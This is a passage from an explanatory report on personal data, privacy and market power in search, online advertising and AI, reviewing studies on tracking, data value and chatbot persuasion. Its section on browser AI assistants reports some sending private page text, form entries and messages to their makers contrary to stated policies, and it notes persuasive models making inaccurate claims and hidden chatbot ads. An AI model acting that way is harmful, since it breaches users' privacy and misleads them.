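The platform pays Ben $38 even though his remaining information is worth only $19 to it, because buying his data saves it $40.50 on Anna's. In total, it pays $47.50 for information worth $200 to it. Anna and Ben give up privacy worth a total of $250 to them, so the trade destroys $50 of value, and closing the market would be better.

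A low price for data is poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. It isn't evidence of monopoly either, because Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low prices and can make matters worse. Breaking up a dominant platform could therefore leave the harm from low data prices in place.

The harm mostly disappears if people resemble each other less or agree more about privacy. With a correlation of 0.3, Ben would still want $182 for his data, and the platform wouldn't buy it. If both of them valued their privacy at only $50, selling the data would create value, although the platform would take most of the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues also propose an intermediary that would remove the information about others from each person's data. If that worked well, Anna could sell her data without exposing Ben.

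### Fixed costs and computing power in AI

The feedback loop starts with users, but a company has to spend heavily to build a large language model before it has any users. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) identify economies of scale that could concentrate the market for such models. They trace these largely to the high fixed cost of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

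Suppose that training a model costs $2 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year. In a year when it trains one model, a company with 100 million customers needs $70 from each to break even, while a company with 10 million needs $250. The larger company could charge $80 and make a profit, but the smaller one would lose money at that price. A large railway has the same kind of advantage over a smaller one.

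Computing power strengthens this effect. In a November 2024 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2024), Korinek estimated that the effective computing power used to train AI models was growing about tenfold a year. Companies kept investing because performance improved predictably with more computing power. At that rate, a company that stood still for two years would have a hundredth of the leaders' effective computing power. Some people already worried that suitable training data was running out, but Korinek expected that synthetic data, more efficient training and more computing after training could keep models improving. All three make records of users less important.

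Korinek and Vipra also describe fierce competition among the leading companies. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a wiki entry about the paper, cites price competition and a new company's rise to the top in 17 months as evidence against the paper's warnings. The speed of that rise suggests that a new company could overcome an established company's advantage in user data. Low prices are weaker evidence. If customers see the models as interchangeable, a price war pushes the price towards the $50 running cost in the example, and no company recovers the $2 billion. Some companies may then leave the market or sell themselves to a richer company.

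The argument that the market will become concentrated would fail if the market grew faster than the cost of training, since it could then support several companies. The argument would also weaken if extra computing power stopped improving models, because trailing companies would have time to catch up. Open-weight models challenge it more immediately, since a new company can start from one without paying for the original training. The company still has to pay for the computers that run the model, so data centre owners could keep their power even if model developers lost theirs.

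User data could become more important again. A chatbot that remembers a customer's projects gets better for that customer (within-user learning), and a company that trains on conversations can also improve the chatbot for other customers (across-user learning). Hagiu and Wright consider this combination the hardest to compete with. But the data matters only if the model learns something from the conversations that rivals can't buy or generate. Speech recognition is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to profit from such data. The software once had to learn each user's voice, but researchers then used existing databases to train systems that could understand almost anyone, and many companies entered the market.

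Concentration in AI can also harm people who never use the product. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) take the AI supplier's market power as given and examine its effects on a country that imports AI. They assume that companies there choose whether to adopt AI, and that adoption lowers costs but displaces some workers, who then compete for other jobs and push down wages.

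In the model, these workers suffer a "double harm" under certain conditions. Their real wages fall when AI is cheap and companies adopt it, then fall again if the AI supplier raises its price, because the things workers buy become more expensive. The supplier's price is limited by what people would charge for the same work. If a person can do a task for $30, the supplier has to charge less than $30, and if displaced workers become willing to do it for $20, the supplier has to charge less than $20.

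The supplier can charge a fee for each use, which raises the cost of every extra unit its customers produce, or a fee for access, which keeps some companies out of the market. A monopolist typically charges both, so if a government caps only one, the supplier will recover money through the other. Athey and Scott Morton find that regulating both fees, together with policies that help displaced workers into other jobs, can raise national welfare. Their conclusions about market power would be much weaker if several suppliers, or good open-weight models, kept prices close to cost. The first fall in wages could still happen, because cheap AI causes it.

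## Experiments on what personal data is worth to a firm

A data feedback loop works only if extra records noticeably improve a product and users then move to the better product. The economic models don't establish how large either effect is, but researchers have measured both in web search. Others have measured how much advertisers lose when tracking data disappears, and how much personal details help persuade someone.

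### Search results with more and less data

The cleanest test took place at Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich that closed soon afterwards. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025), the company ran the same algorithm with different amounts of its click data, from all of it down to a thousandth. The 5,000 test queries came from a week of searches by German users in April 2020. Two research assistants and more than 500 paid online workers rated the results for 493 of these queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced each result.

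For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about a fifth of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. These rare queries, each typed about once a week, made up 74% of the traffic.

Because the algorithm stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the data. The experiment probably understates the effect, since a company with less data would also train a worse algorithm. But the researchers could only remove data, so they could not test how Cliqz would have performed with Google's logs, and Klein and colleagues leave open whether it could have caught up. "Rare" also means rare among the people whose searches Cliqz recorded, so a query that one of them typed once that week may have reached Google thousands of times.

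Klein and colleagues tested results that were the same for every user. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) used Yahoo data to examine whether a search engine learns faster when it also has longer histories of individual users. A 2019 draft of the study, *Data Network Effects*, used about 80 million searches from July 2010 and counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. Among queries that started with a 25% success rate, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points over 10,000 searches when Yahoo had longer user histories, compared with 4.8 points when the histories were short.

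This is Hagiu and Wright's combination of within-user and across-user learning. The evidence is weaker than that from Cliqz, however, because nobody assigned the histories at random. People who search often may search for different things than other people, or be better at choosing a result. The "long" histories also contained only about five searches per user in the logs, against about three for the short ones, so the study provides little evidence about a company with ten years of somebody's searches.

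An earlier study found no benefit from keeping data longer. After pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search logs from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its own from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, used British browsing data to check whether people leaving these search engines became more likely to go straight to a search site, which would suggest that their first search had failed. They found no such increase compared with the other large search engines, and no detectable change in 2011, when Yahoo raised its retention period to 18 months.

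The companies mostly removed details that tied searches to people, such as IP addresses. They could still have kept counts of which links people clicked for each query, the information Cliqz's algorithm used. The two-month estimate for Yahoo is also too imprecise to rule out an increase of about a quarter in the average search site's share of clicks leaving a search engine, which was 0.85% in the data. Tucker had received money from Google for other research.

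### What Google's data would do for Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026, first released in January 2025) estimated both how much data improves results and how users respond. For the first estimate, they used Bing's logs to follow 43,991 queries that Bing had not seen in the previous year. Clicks can fall for reasons unrelated to data, such as a news story getting old, so the researchers counted only changes that came from Bing replacing its top result. Their estimates imply that each doubling of the searches recorded for a query raised the share of users who clicked the top result by roughly half a percentage point. With Google's data, Bing's average share would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

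For the second part, 2,354 American desktop users installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. Almost all of them used Google. When the researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine and helped them set it, only 1.2% picked Bing. The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. When they chose again after the two weeks, without payment, a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of the people who actively chose to stay said Bing was better than they had expected.

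The extension also made Bing worse for some people in the paid group by reversing the order of its results. They rated Bing lower, but its share among them fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, and the true effect could be anything from no change to a 9-point drop.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated several policies for the US desktop market:

| Policy | Google's share | Gain to users, per person per year |
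|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | None |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users choose a search engine at installation | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
| Bing is the permanent default | 50.0% | A loss of $72.91 |

Data sharing has almost no effect in the simulation because Bing's results get only slightly better and few Google users find out. The feedback loop is weak for the same reasons. When a policy brings Bing more users, the data they produce adds only about 1% to the policy's effect on market shares.

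Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the data estimates are the least certain part of the study. The estimates depend on the assumption that what holds for new queries holds for all queries. The participants were online survey takers who were richer and better educated than Americans in general. The experiment also left out phones, where changing the default may be harder. Several of the researchers have worked for Microsoft, and one has consulted for Google in litigation. Even so, the estimated effect of data sharing would have to be too low by a very large factor to rival the effect of getting people to try Bing.

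### Why the search studies disagree

Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary for competition in search, though probably not sufficient, while Allcott and colleagues conclude that it would barely matter. Their measurements are compatible, however. In Schäfer and Sapi's published results, the click rate rises by 3 to 5 percentage points as a query goes from 1 recorded search to 5,000. The curve that Allcott and colleagues estimated gives a rise of 6.1 points for the same change, so they find the larger benefit from data even though they are the most dismissive of sharing it.

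The conclusions differ mainly because the companies start with different amounts of data. If every doubling of data adds half a percentage point, a company with a quarter of Google's data is two doublings, or 1 point, behind. A company with a ten-thousandth of Google's data is more than 13 doublings, or almost 7 points, behind. Bing is more like the first company, and Cliqz was more like the second.

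The same arithmetic helps explain why Chiou and Tucker found no effect. Cutting the logs from 18 months to 6 is less than two halvings, so even if Bing had deleted the older logs completely, the expected loss would have been under 1 point, which their measure could easily miss.

A better search engine may also fail to win users. Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, but global market shares hardly changed over the next year and a half. Klein and colleagues suggest this as a test of whether a better algorithm can make up for less data. It is a poor test if most Google users never tried the new Bing, as the experiment by Allcott and colleagues would lead one to expect.

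These results only partly fit Prüfer and Schottmüller's tipping model. Rare queries keep a small rival behind, as the model requires. But the model also requires that users choose search engines by quality, and users hardly reacted when the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results. A lack of data seems to be a serious obstacle for a new search engine but only a minor reason that Microsoft trails Google.

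All this evidence comes from search engines that rank links partly by what earlier users clicked. A chatbot that reads web pages and writes an answer may need those clicks less, especially for an unusual question, because it can work from the meaning of the words. If so, this evidence would overstate how much user data protects an AI company from competitors.

### What advertisers lose without outside data

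Online shops often install a small piece of code from Meta called a pixel. When somebody buys a pair of shoes, the pixel reports the purchase to Meta, whose software uses such reports to predict who else will buy. This is the most commercially useful form of third-party tracking because Meta can use it to see which advertisements led to a sale.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured what those reports add. They ran experiments on small slices of 70,909 live campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Meta aimed one slice of each campaign, as usual, at people it expected to buy, and another at people it expected to click, which it can predict from activity on its own apps. Within each slice, Meta withheld the advertisements from about a tenth of the people, chosen at random, so the researchers could count only the extra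 customers the advertisements produced.

With the purchase data, the median campaign paid $38.16 for each extra customer. Without it, the cost would be $49.93, or 31% more. About nine in ten campaigns did worse when they lost the data.

If an advertiser will pay only a fixed amount for a customer, its advertising on Meta is worth about a quarter less when Meta cannot track people outside Facebook and Instagram. That loss is much larger than the few percent that would have refuted Zuboff's account of behavioural surplus. Part of the remaining three-quarters comes from Meta's own records of what people do on Facebook and Instagram, which the experiment left in place. The experiment measured only the value of tracking people elsewhere, so the value of all personal data must be higher.

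The experiment changed one campaign at a time. If every advertiser lost the data at once, they would probably bid less, and lower ad prices would offset some of the damage. Meta would also look for substitutes for the data. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta during the study. The company could check the paper for confidential information but had no right to block the findings.

Wernerfelt and colleagues emphasise the harm to small advertisers, who at the median would gain 17.6 fewer customers per $1,000 spent, against 3.8 fewer for large ones. But small advertisers start out gaining far more customers for their money. Their cost per extra customer would rise by 28%, from $12.37 to $15.82, while the cost for large advertisers would rise by 39%. Whether privacy rules hit small businesses hardest therefore depends on the measure, and a company lobbying against such rules has an obvious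 reason to prefer the number of customers lost.

### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, so Meta lost much of the data that Wernerfelt and colleagues removed experimentally, and lost it for many advertisers at once.

Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on online shops in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*. Their 2024 working paper describes data from more than 4,200 firms that advertised on Meta, Google and TikTok. They compared ads that Meta aimed at likely buyers with ads from the same firms that it aimed at likely clickers. The click rate on the ads aimed at buyers fell by 37% relative to the others, because aiming at buyers depends much more on data from outside Meta.

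The firms moved some of their spending to Google, but this did not make up for the loss. Depending on the method, those that had relied most on Meta lost 8% to 40% of their revenue relative to less exposed firms, and smaller firms bore most of the decline. An earlier version of Aridor's study found that dependent firms received 26.2% fewer orders from new customers.

A range from 8% to 40% is very wide. Apple also did not choose at random which firms would suffer. It introduced its prompt as shops were reopening after pandemic lockdowns, so young online brands that had grown through Facebook might have lost sales to physical shops anyway. The comparison between two kinds of advertisement is more convincing than the revenue figures, since reopening should have affected both kinds similarly.

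Meta's own losses were smaller than those of its most dependent customers. In February 2022 its finance chief told investors that Apple's change would cost the company about $10 billion that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta had a grievance against Apple, so this estimate is unlikely to be too low. Meta's revenue fell slightly in 2022, then grew quickly again. It recovered from losing a valuable kind of data partly because it still had its users, its own records and the money to build better prediction software.

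Apple's prompt gives mixed support to the claim that privacy strengthens the biggest companies. It hurt Meta, one of the largest, and sent advertisers to Google, which was even larger. It also showed that Apple could set the terms for a whole industry without any legislature's involvement. The French competition authority later used the findings of Aridor and colleagues to counter Apple's argument that the prompt had not harmed advertisers, according to the University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs*.

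### The GDPR and the largest vendors

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricted the use of personal data from May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring their audiences. In the week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Concentration among the vendors rose by 17%, because sites were more likely to keep the big ones.

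The increase was mainly among vendors that handle personal data, and it came from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook. A vendor's relative share can grow just because sites drop other vendors. If a site uses Google and four small vendors and then drops one of the small ones, Google's share of that site's vendors rises from 20% to 25%, although Google has gained nothing. The law may have reduced tracking and increased concentration at the same time.

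Johnson and colleagues report that the fall in vendor use and the rise in concentration had both disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A separate study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it. Sites reduced their connections to vendors even when they served audiences outside the EU and the law did not apply to them.

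Stricter privacy rules therefore strengthened the largest firms relative to their smaller rivals, for about half a year in the market as a whole and for longer in advertising. Johnson and colleagues found that requests for consent did not explain the change. One plausible reason is that website owners who feared a fine trusted a well-known vendor to comply with the law, or thought they could not do without that vendor.

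Both Apple's prompt and the GDPR made it harder for companies to pass data to each other. This does less harm to companies that collect data on their own services, as Google does in search. A rule that also restricted how companies use data from their own services could instead reduce concentration, but neither case tested such a rule.

The same pattern would probably appear among AI companies. A limit on buying or sharing conversations would hardly affect the owner of a popular chatbot, which collects them directly, but it could stop a newcomer from catching up.

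### Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

Zuboff's largest claim is that surveillance gives companies the power to steer people. The Meta experiment is a first test of this, because it recorded what people bought with and without the advertisements. In the average campaign, 76 of about 22,400 people eligible to see the advertisements bought something that week, or 3.4 in every 1,000. Among the 2,500 or so people Meta kept from seeing them, 7 did, or 2.8 in every 1,000. These are rounded averages, but they suggest that most of the buyers would have bought anyway and that the advertisements changed the behaviour of fewer than one person in 1,000.

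Effects of that size can be worth billions of dollars to a company that reaches billions of people. They are far from the 5% that Zuboff's drugstore data scientist thought good enough. They fit Doctorow's view that targeting mostly finds people who were already likely to buy, although the extra customers are real and some were still buying six months later.

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can argue with someone for ten minutes. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a topic online against another person or against GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who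 lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human, and the facts did not detectably help human debaters.

A much larger study found that personal data adds very little to persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Conversations with the strongest models moved opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. Personalising the conversation added about half a point on average. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and a better prompt by as much as 27%. The models that persuaded best filled their replies with factual claims, and they also tended to get more of those claims wrong.

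The two results are closer than they look, partly because odds make an effect sound large. An 81% increase means that, leaving out ties, the personalised model was more persuasive than the human about 64 times in 100. That figure reflects both replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the personal facts, so it does not isolate what the facts added. With 900 participants, the estimate is also rough, with a plausible range from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal information, and had enough participants to detect a difference of half a point.

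Other experiments mostly support the smaller figure. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 the demographic and political details of 8,587 people and asked it to write a message for each. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not reliably more persuasive than untailored ones. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin and colleagues (2023) did find an advantage in choosing the best message for each group, mainly on one of the two issues they tested, but using more than one personal characteristic to choose the message brought no further gain. These results weaken the case for the extraction imperative, at least in politics.

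These experiments gave the persuader facts such as a person's age and party, which are crude compared with the years of searches, purchases and private conversations that a large platform has. The best-known attempt to use richer data is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), in which Matz and colleagues inferred people's personalities from their Facebook likes. In campaigns that reached 3.5 million people, advertisements that matched a person's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than advertisements that did not. But Eckles and colleagues pointed out in a 2018 reply that Facebook's software decided which users saw each version, so the groups may have differed in more than the message.

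A chatbot may also have less use for a stored profile than an advertiser does, because people tell it what they think and why they disagree, and it can answer the objection they have just typed. If the ability to persuade comes mainly from the model and its training, a company could gain this influence without first watching anyone, and limits on data collection would do little to prevent it. Rules on what companies may train a model to do, or on disclosing who is paying, would address it more directly.

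Tang and colleagues ran an early experiment on advertising inside chatbots for *GenAI Advertising* (2024). They built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements, and rated the answers more highly when the advertisements were unlabelled. Once they learned about the advertisements, they called them manipulative and intrusive. Because all the advertisements were personalised, the experiment can't show whether the personal data helped, but an advertiser without such data would also have benefited from participants' trouble noticing the advertisements.

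## Measurements of tracking and of market shares in AI

Meta can learn about a purchase on another company's website only if that site carries Meta's code or passes on the information some other way. The number of sites and apps that carry a company's code therefore roughly limits what it can learn through third-party tracking. Published figures on tracking by the same company can differ by a factor of two or more, partly because researchers count different things.

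### Counting trackers on sites and in apps

Researchers usually measure tracking by sending an automated browser to a long list of web pages, logging every outside domain that each page contacts, and comparing those domains with a catalogue of known trackers. Habib and colleagues used this method for *Privacy*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, and found at least one tracker on 75% of desktop pages and at least three on 39%. Passiro's *Cookie & Tracker Insights* covers almost 199,000 websites that the company scanned for compliance with cookie rules, but it doesn't explain how Passiro chose them.

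Ghostery, which makes tracker-blocking software, measures tracking with reports from its users' browsers. Its *Trackers rank* orders individual trackers by reach, so a company with several trackers appears several times.

A tracker's share of sites can be very different from its share of visits. Suppose one of ten websites gets 91 of every 100 visits and the other nine get one each. A tracker on the nine small sites is on 90% of sites but records 9% of visits.

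| Measurement | Google | Meta | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in HTTP Archive's 2025 crawl | 61% | 22% | Not given | 6% (Bing) |
| Reach of the company's top advertising tracker, Ghostery | 39.6% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Websites in Passiro's scans | 82.7% | 22.3% | 14.4% | 15.4% |

Google is far ahead on every measure, but the highest figures exaggerate its tracking. HTTP Archive's 61% is the reach of Google APIs, a service that also delivers ordinary parts of a page, such as fonts. DoubleClick, Google's advertising domain, was on 32% of pages and set cookies on 20% of desktop sites. Google still learns from a font request that a particular device loaded a page, but the request isn't evidence that Google added the visit to an advertising profile.

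Meta's reach is harder to determine. Ghostery's *WhoTracksMe* reports that Meta's pixel is on 41.2% of 10,000 popular websites, almost six times the reach of Facebook's tracker in Ghostery's own ranking. The same page reports Google trackers in 69.2% of all web traffic, but trackers of any kind in only 36.6% of traffic to the top 10,000 sites. These figures are difficult to reconcile, so the order of the companies is more reliable than any single percentage.

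Many smaller companies track people too. Ghostery counts an average of five trackers per site and more than ten on about a tenth of the top 10,000 sites, while Passiro has logged 1,274 tracking vendors. These counts are some evidence against Doctorow's view that monopoly is the root problem, although a small vendor that sees 1% of the web can't build the kind of profile that Google can.

Apps are harder to inspect. Researchers can unpack an app and search it for known tracking code, which shows what the app is able to send. They can also run it on a test phone and intercept its traffic, which shows what it actually sends, but only during the test. *Third Party Tracking in the Mobile Ecosystem* (Binns et al., 2018) used the first method on almost a million Android apps and found that about 88% could send data to Google's parent company, 43% to Facebook, 23% to Microsoft and 18% to Amazon.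 The study collected the apps before the GDPR applied and before Apple introduced its tracking prompt, so the figures are a poor guide to phones today.

All these counts exclude what companies record on their own services. Amazon ranks well below Google in the table, but it doesn't need a tracker to know what its customers buy from it.

### Tracking after people opt out

Some browsers can send a signal called Global Privacy Control, which tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. Californian law requires companies to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. In March 2026 the privacy company webXray tested compliance by visiting more than 7,000 popular websites from a home internet address in California.

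Even with the opt-out signal on, 55% of the sites set advertising cookies, according to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*. Google's advertising systems behaved as if the user had not opted out in 86% of page loads, Meta's in 69% and Microsoft's in 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech platforms continue tracking users who opt out, audit finds*.

In The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the audit was based on a misunderstanding of how Google's products work. Microsoft said it stops sharing the data for personalised advertising when it receives the signal, but may still need some cookies to operate its service.

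Microsoft's answer could be true, because outsiders can see the cookie but not how the company later uses it. The same problem limits webXray's estimate of $5.8 billion in possible liability, which depends on courts treating the cookies as violations. Still, people who opt out cannot check whether the companies complied, and the companies that hold the records should bear the burden of proof.

### Computer-vision research in surveillance patents

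Software that interprets images can turn camera footage into a record of what people do offline. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, measured how often research on such software leads to surveillance patents. They took papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, found the patents that cited them, and searched those patents for words that indicate surveillance.

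Among the papers cited in patents, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, because patents also cited more of the research. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025. According to Nature Asia, the study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, and in a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people.

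The keyword test can count patents that have little to do with surveillance. Inventors want broad patents, so a patent for a warehouse robot might list security monitoring among a dozen possible uses, and many patents never become products. Kalluri and colleagues also define surveillance more broadly than most people would. Their category of human data includes images of offices and roads, and would include software that helps a car avoid pedestrians. The 79% applies only to papers that patents cite, not to computer-vision research as a whole.

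The rise is harder to dismiss because the study used the same test for each decade, though later patents might list more uses. The rise supports the claim that automation makes recording easier, but gives much less support to the claim that a few companies are responsible. Large technology companies and leading universities are both among the biggest producers of this research. At 74% of the institutions with enough papers to compare, most of the papers cited in patents were cited in surveillance patents.

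### What AI assistants record

A search engine mostly tracks what people do on its own pages, but an AI assistant installed as a browser extension could track every page the user opens, including those behind a password.

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten popular assistants for the Chrome browser. They routed a laptop's traffic through software that let them read it, then visited 20 websites with each assistant. Half the sites were private, such as a university health portal, an email account and a tax form. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and answer a question about it.

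Nine of the ten assistants sent requests to their makers' servers instead of contacting an AI model directly from the browser. Many also sent the text of the page, including medical records and students' grades. One assistant, Merlin, also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number, and sent the user's questions to Google Analytics. Another, Harpa, sent private messages to its server even though its page in the Chrome store said it did not collect or sell user data.

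Other assistants worked while collecting less data. When a user asked Perplexity for a summary, it sent the page's address to its own server, which fetched the page separately and so couldn't read pages behind the user's login. Wiseone asked permission before working on each new site. An assistant needs to read a page to summarise it, but its maker chooses how much it reads and what data to keep, just as Google chose to keep search logs.

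Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants formed profiles. They used searches and chats to present the user as a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding, then asked the assistants yes-or-no questions about him. Four assistants answered correctly about all five characteristics. But two of these, Sider and Monica, had already answered yes on age and interests before the researchers revealed anything, so they may have been guessing. Browsing pages that hinted at the same facts, without asking the assistant anything, added little. None of the ten assistants monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking in the background, although some responded automatically when the user ran a search.

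Most of these assistants came from small companies, so the audit is better evidence of what an assistant can do from inside the browser than of what Google or OpenAI does. The best comparison of the large developers is based on their written policies. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appeared to train models on consumers' chats by default. They inferred this for Amazon from a notice in its chatbot, because its privacy policy did not mention AI training.

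The companies kept chats for very different periods. King and colleagues judged that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept them indefinitely. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had seen them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had refused to let them be used for training, and for five years otherwise. All six companies appeared to keep at least some chats for longer, for example to investigate abuse.

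Google, Meta and Microsoft could also train on data from their other products. Microsoft's policy listed data from Bing, its news site and people's interactions with advertisements, though Microsoft said it first removed names, addresses and other identifying details. The companies typically excluded business customers' data from training unless those customers agreed, but consumers had to find an opt-out, and King and colleagues could not find a clear one at Meta.

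This pattern fits the difference in bargaining power between businesses and households. It also gives some support to Feldman and colleagues' prediction that AI companies would rely more on personal data whatever their business model. Anthropic sold subscriptions and access to its models rather than advertising, and had used chats for training only if users agreed. In August 2025 it announced that it would use them unless users objected.

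Policies are weak evidence of practice, however. They tend to describe what a company "may" do, and most of those in the study date from May 2025. They also don't show whether the chats improved the models enough to matter.

### How conversations lead to advertisements

Using chats to choose advertisements is much closer than training to what Zuboff means by behavioural surplus.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. The advertisements were labelled and appeared below the chatbot's answers. OpenAI matched them to the topic of the current conversation and, if the user allowed personalisation, to earlier chats and to advertisements the user had clicked. It said advertisers would receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not the conversations. It also said it would keep advertisements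 away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

The simplest version of this system resembles search advertising. If somebody asks ChatGPT how to season a frying pan, OpenAI can show an advertisement for cookware without knowing anything else about that person. To use earlier chats as well, OpenAI has to store them. It could measure how much money the stored chats add by withholding them from a random sample of advertisements, much as Wernerfelt and colleagues withheld purchase data at Meta.

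Meta's system relies more on stored records, because the conversation happens in one place and the advertisement can appear in another. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose what they see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who talks to the assistant about hiking may later see advertisements for hiking boots. The company said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or political views for this purpose. People could opt out only by not using the assistant, and Meta initially excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

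Meta already knew a lot about its users' interests, so a chat about hiking may add little to the profile of someone in several hiking groups. But conversations can reveal more than clicks. King and colleagues give the example of a person with HIV who reveals how they caught it while asking for advice. Excluding health from advertising doesn't remove what the person disclosed from the company's records.

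### Why a personal agent could record more than a search engine

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions, which could produce more data. When someone plans a trip to Lisbon, a search engine might record that she searched for hotels and clicked on one. An agent that books the trip might read her calendar to find the dates, her email to find out that a friend uses a wheelchair, and her bank details to pay. The data would also include which hotels she rejected and why, what she paid, and whether she later cancelled.

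Advertisers usually have to infer a person's reasons and connect a click to a later purchase. A company that owns an AI agent could have the reasons, the click and the purchase in one record. It could use that record to serve the customer better and to learn what similar customers want. Hagiu and Wright consider this combination the hardest to compete with.

Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, warns that a few companies could use AI agents to gain market and political power. The institute is an advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies, so it has a position to defend. Colville (2026), who co-wrote the report, sets out its argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released consumer agents since mid-2026. Colville expects the companies to aim for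 a single assistant through which people shop, read the news and deal with the government. The company that owned this assistant could then charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers, or use personal data to work out the highest price each customer would pay.

Colville's best evidence is about which companies already have the data and customers. A chart with the article links Google's assistant to 29 of the company's own products, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and Microsoft's to 18. A new company would have to ask its users, and sometimes Google or Microsoft, for the same access. But the chart doesn't measure how much data either assistant receives, because some of the products only direct people to the assistant or to the company's other services.

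The rest of the argument is a forecast. Colville writes that commercial pressure will "almost certainly" push a dominant company towards harmful behaviour, but no company dominates the market yet, and Colville agrees that the danger is smaller while people can switch easily. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly predicts that existing platforms, or companies that want to replace them, will control the first successful agents, partly because people find familiar services convenient. On that view, a new company could displace Google and still run the same kind of business.

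Agents may also move tracking from many companies to one. If an agent visits ten hotel websites, the trackers on those sites may record the agent's software instead of the traveller. The agent's owner would then learn more about her while the advertising industry learned less. Counts of trackers would show a fall in tracking even if the total amount of recording stayed the same or rose.

Running the model on the user's device would reduce this risk, because her emails and calendar could stay there. Vekaria and colleagues note that Google has tested small models built into Chrome. The most capable models still need data centres, so for now people may have to choose between the agent that works best and the one that shares the least data.

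### Shares of chatbots, cloud services and chips

According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*, AI now centers on the companies behind the big online platforms. How true that is depends on which part of the industry one measures.

It fits consumer chatbots only partly. The six companies in King and colleagues' study had nearly 90% of the American market in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT alone had more than half. The estimate comes from StatCounter, which counts how often chatbots send visitors to websites carrying its code. So someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour without following a link isn't counted, and a chatbot that includes many links in its answers looks more popular than it is. The figures also miss much of the use of AI inside other products, such as office software.

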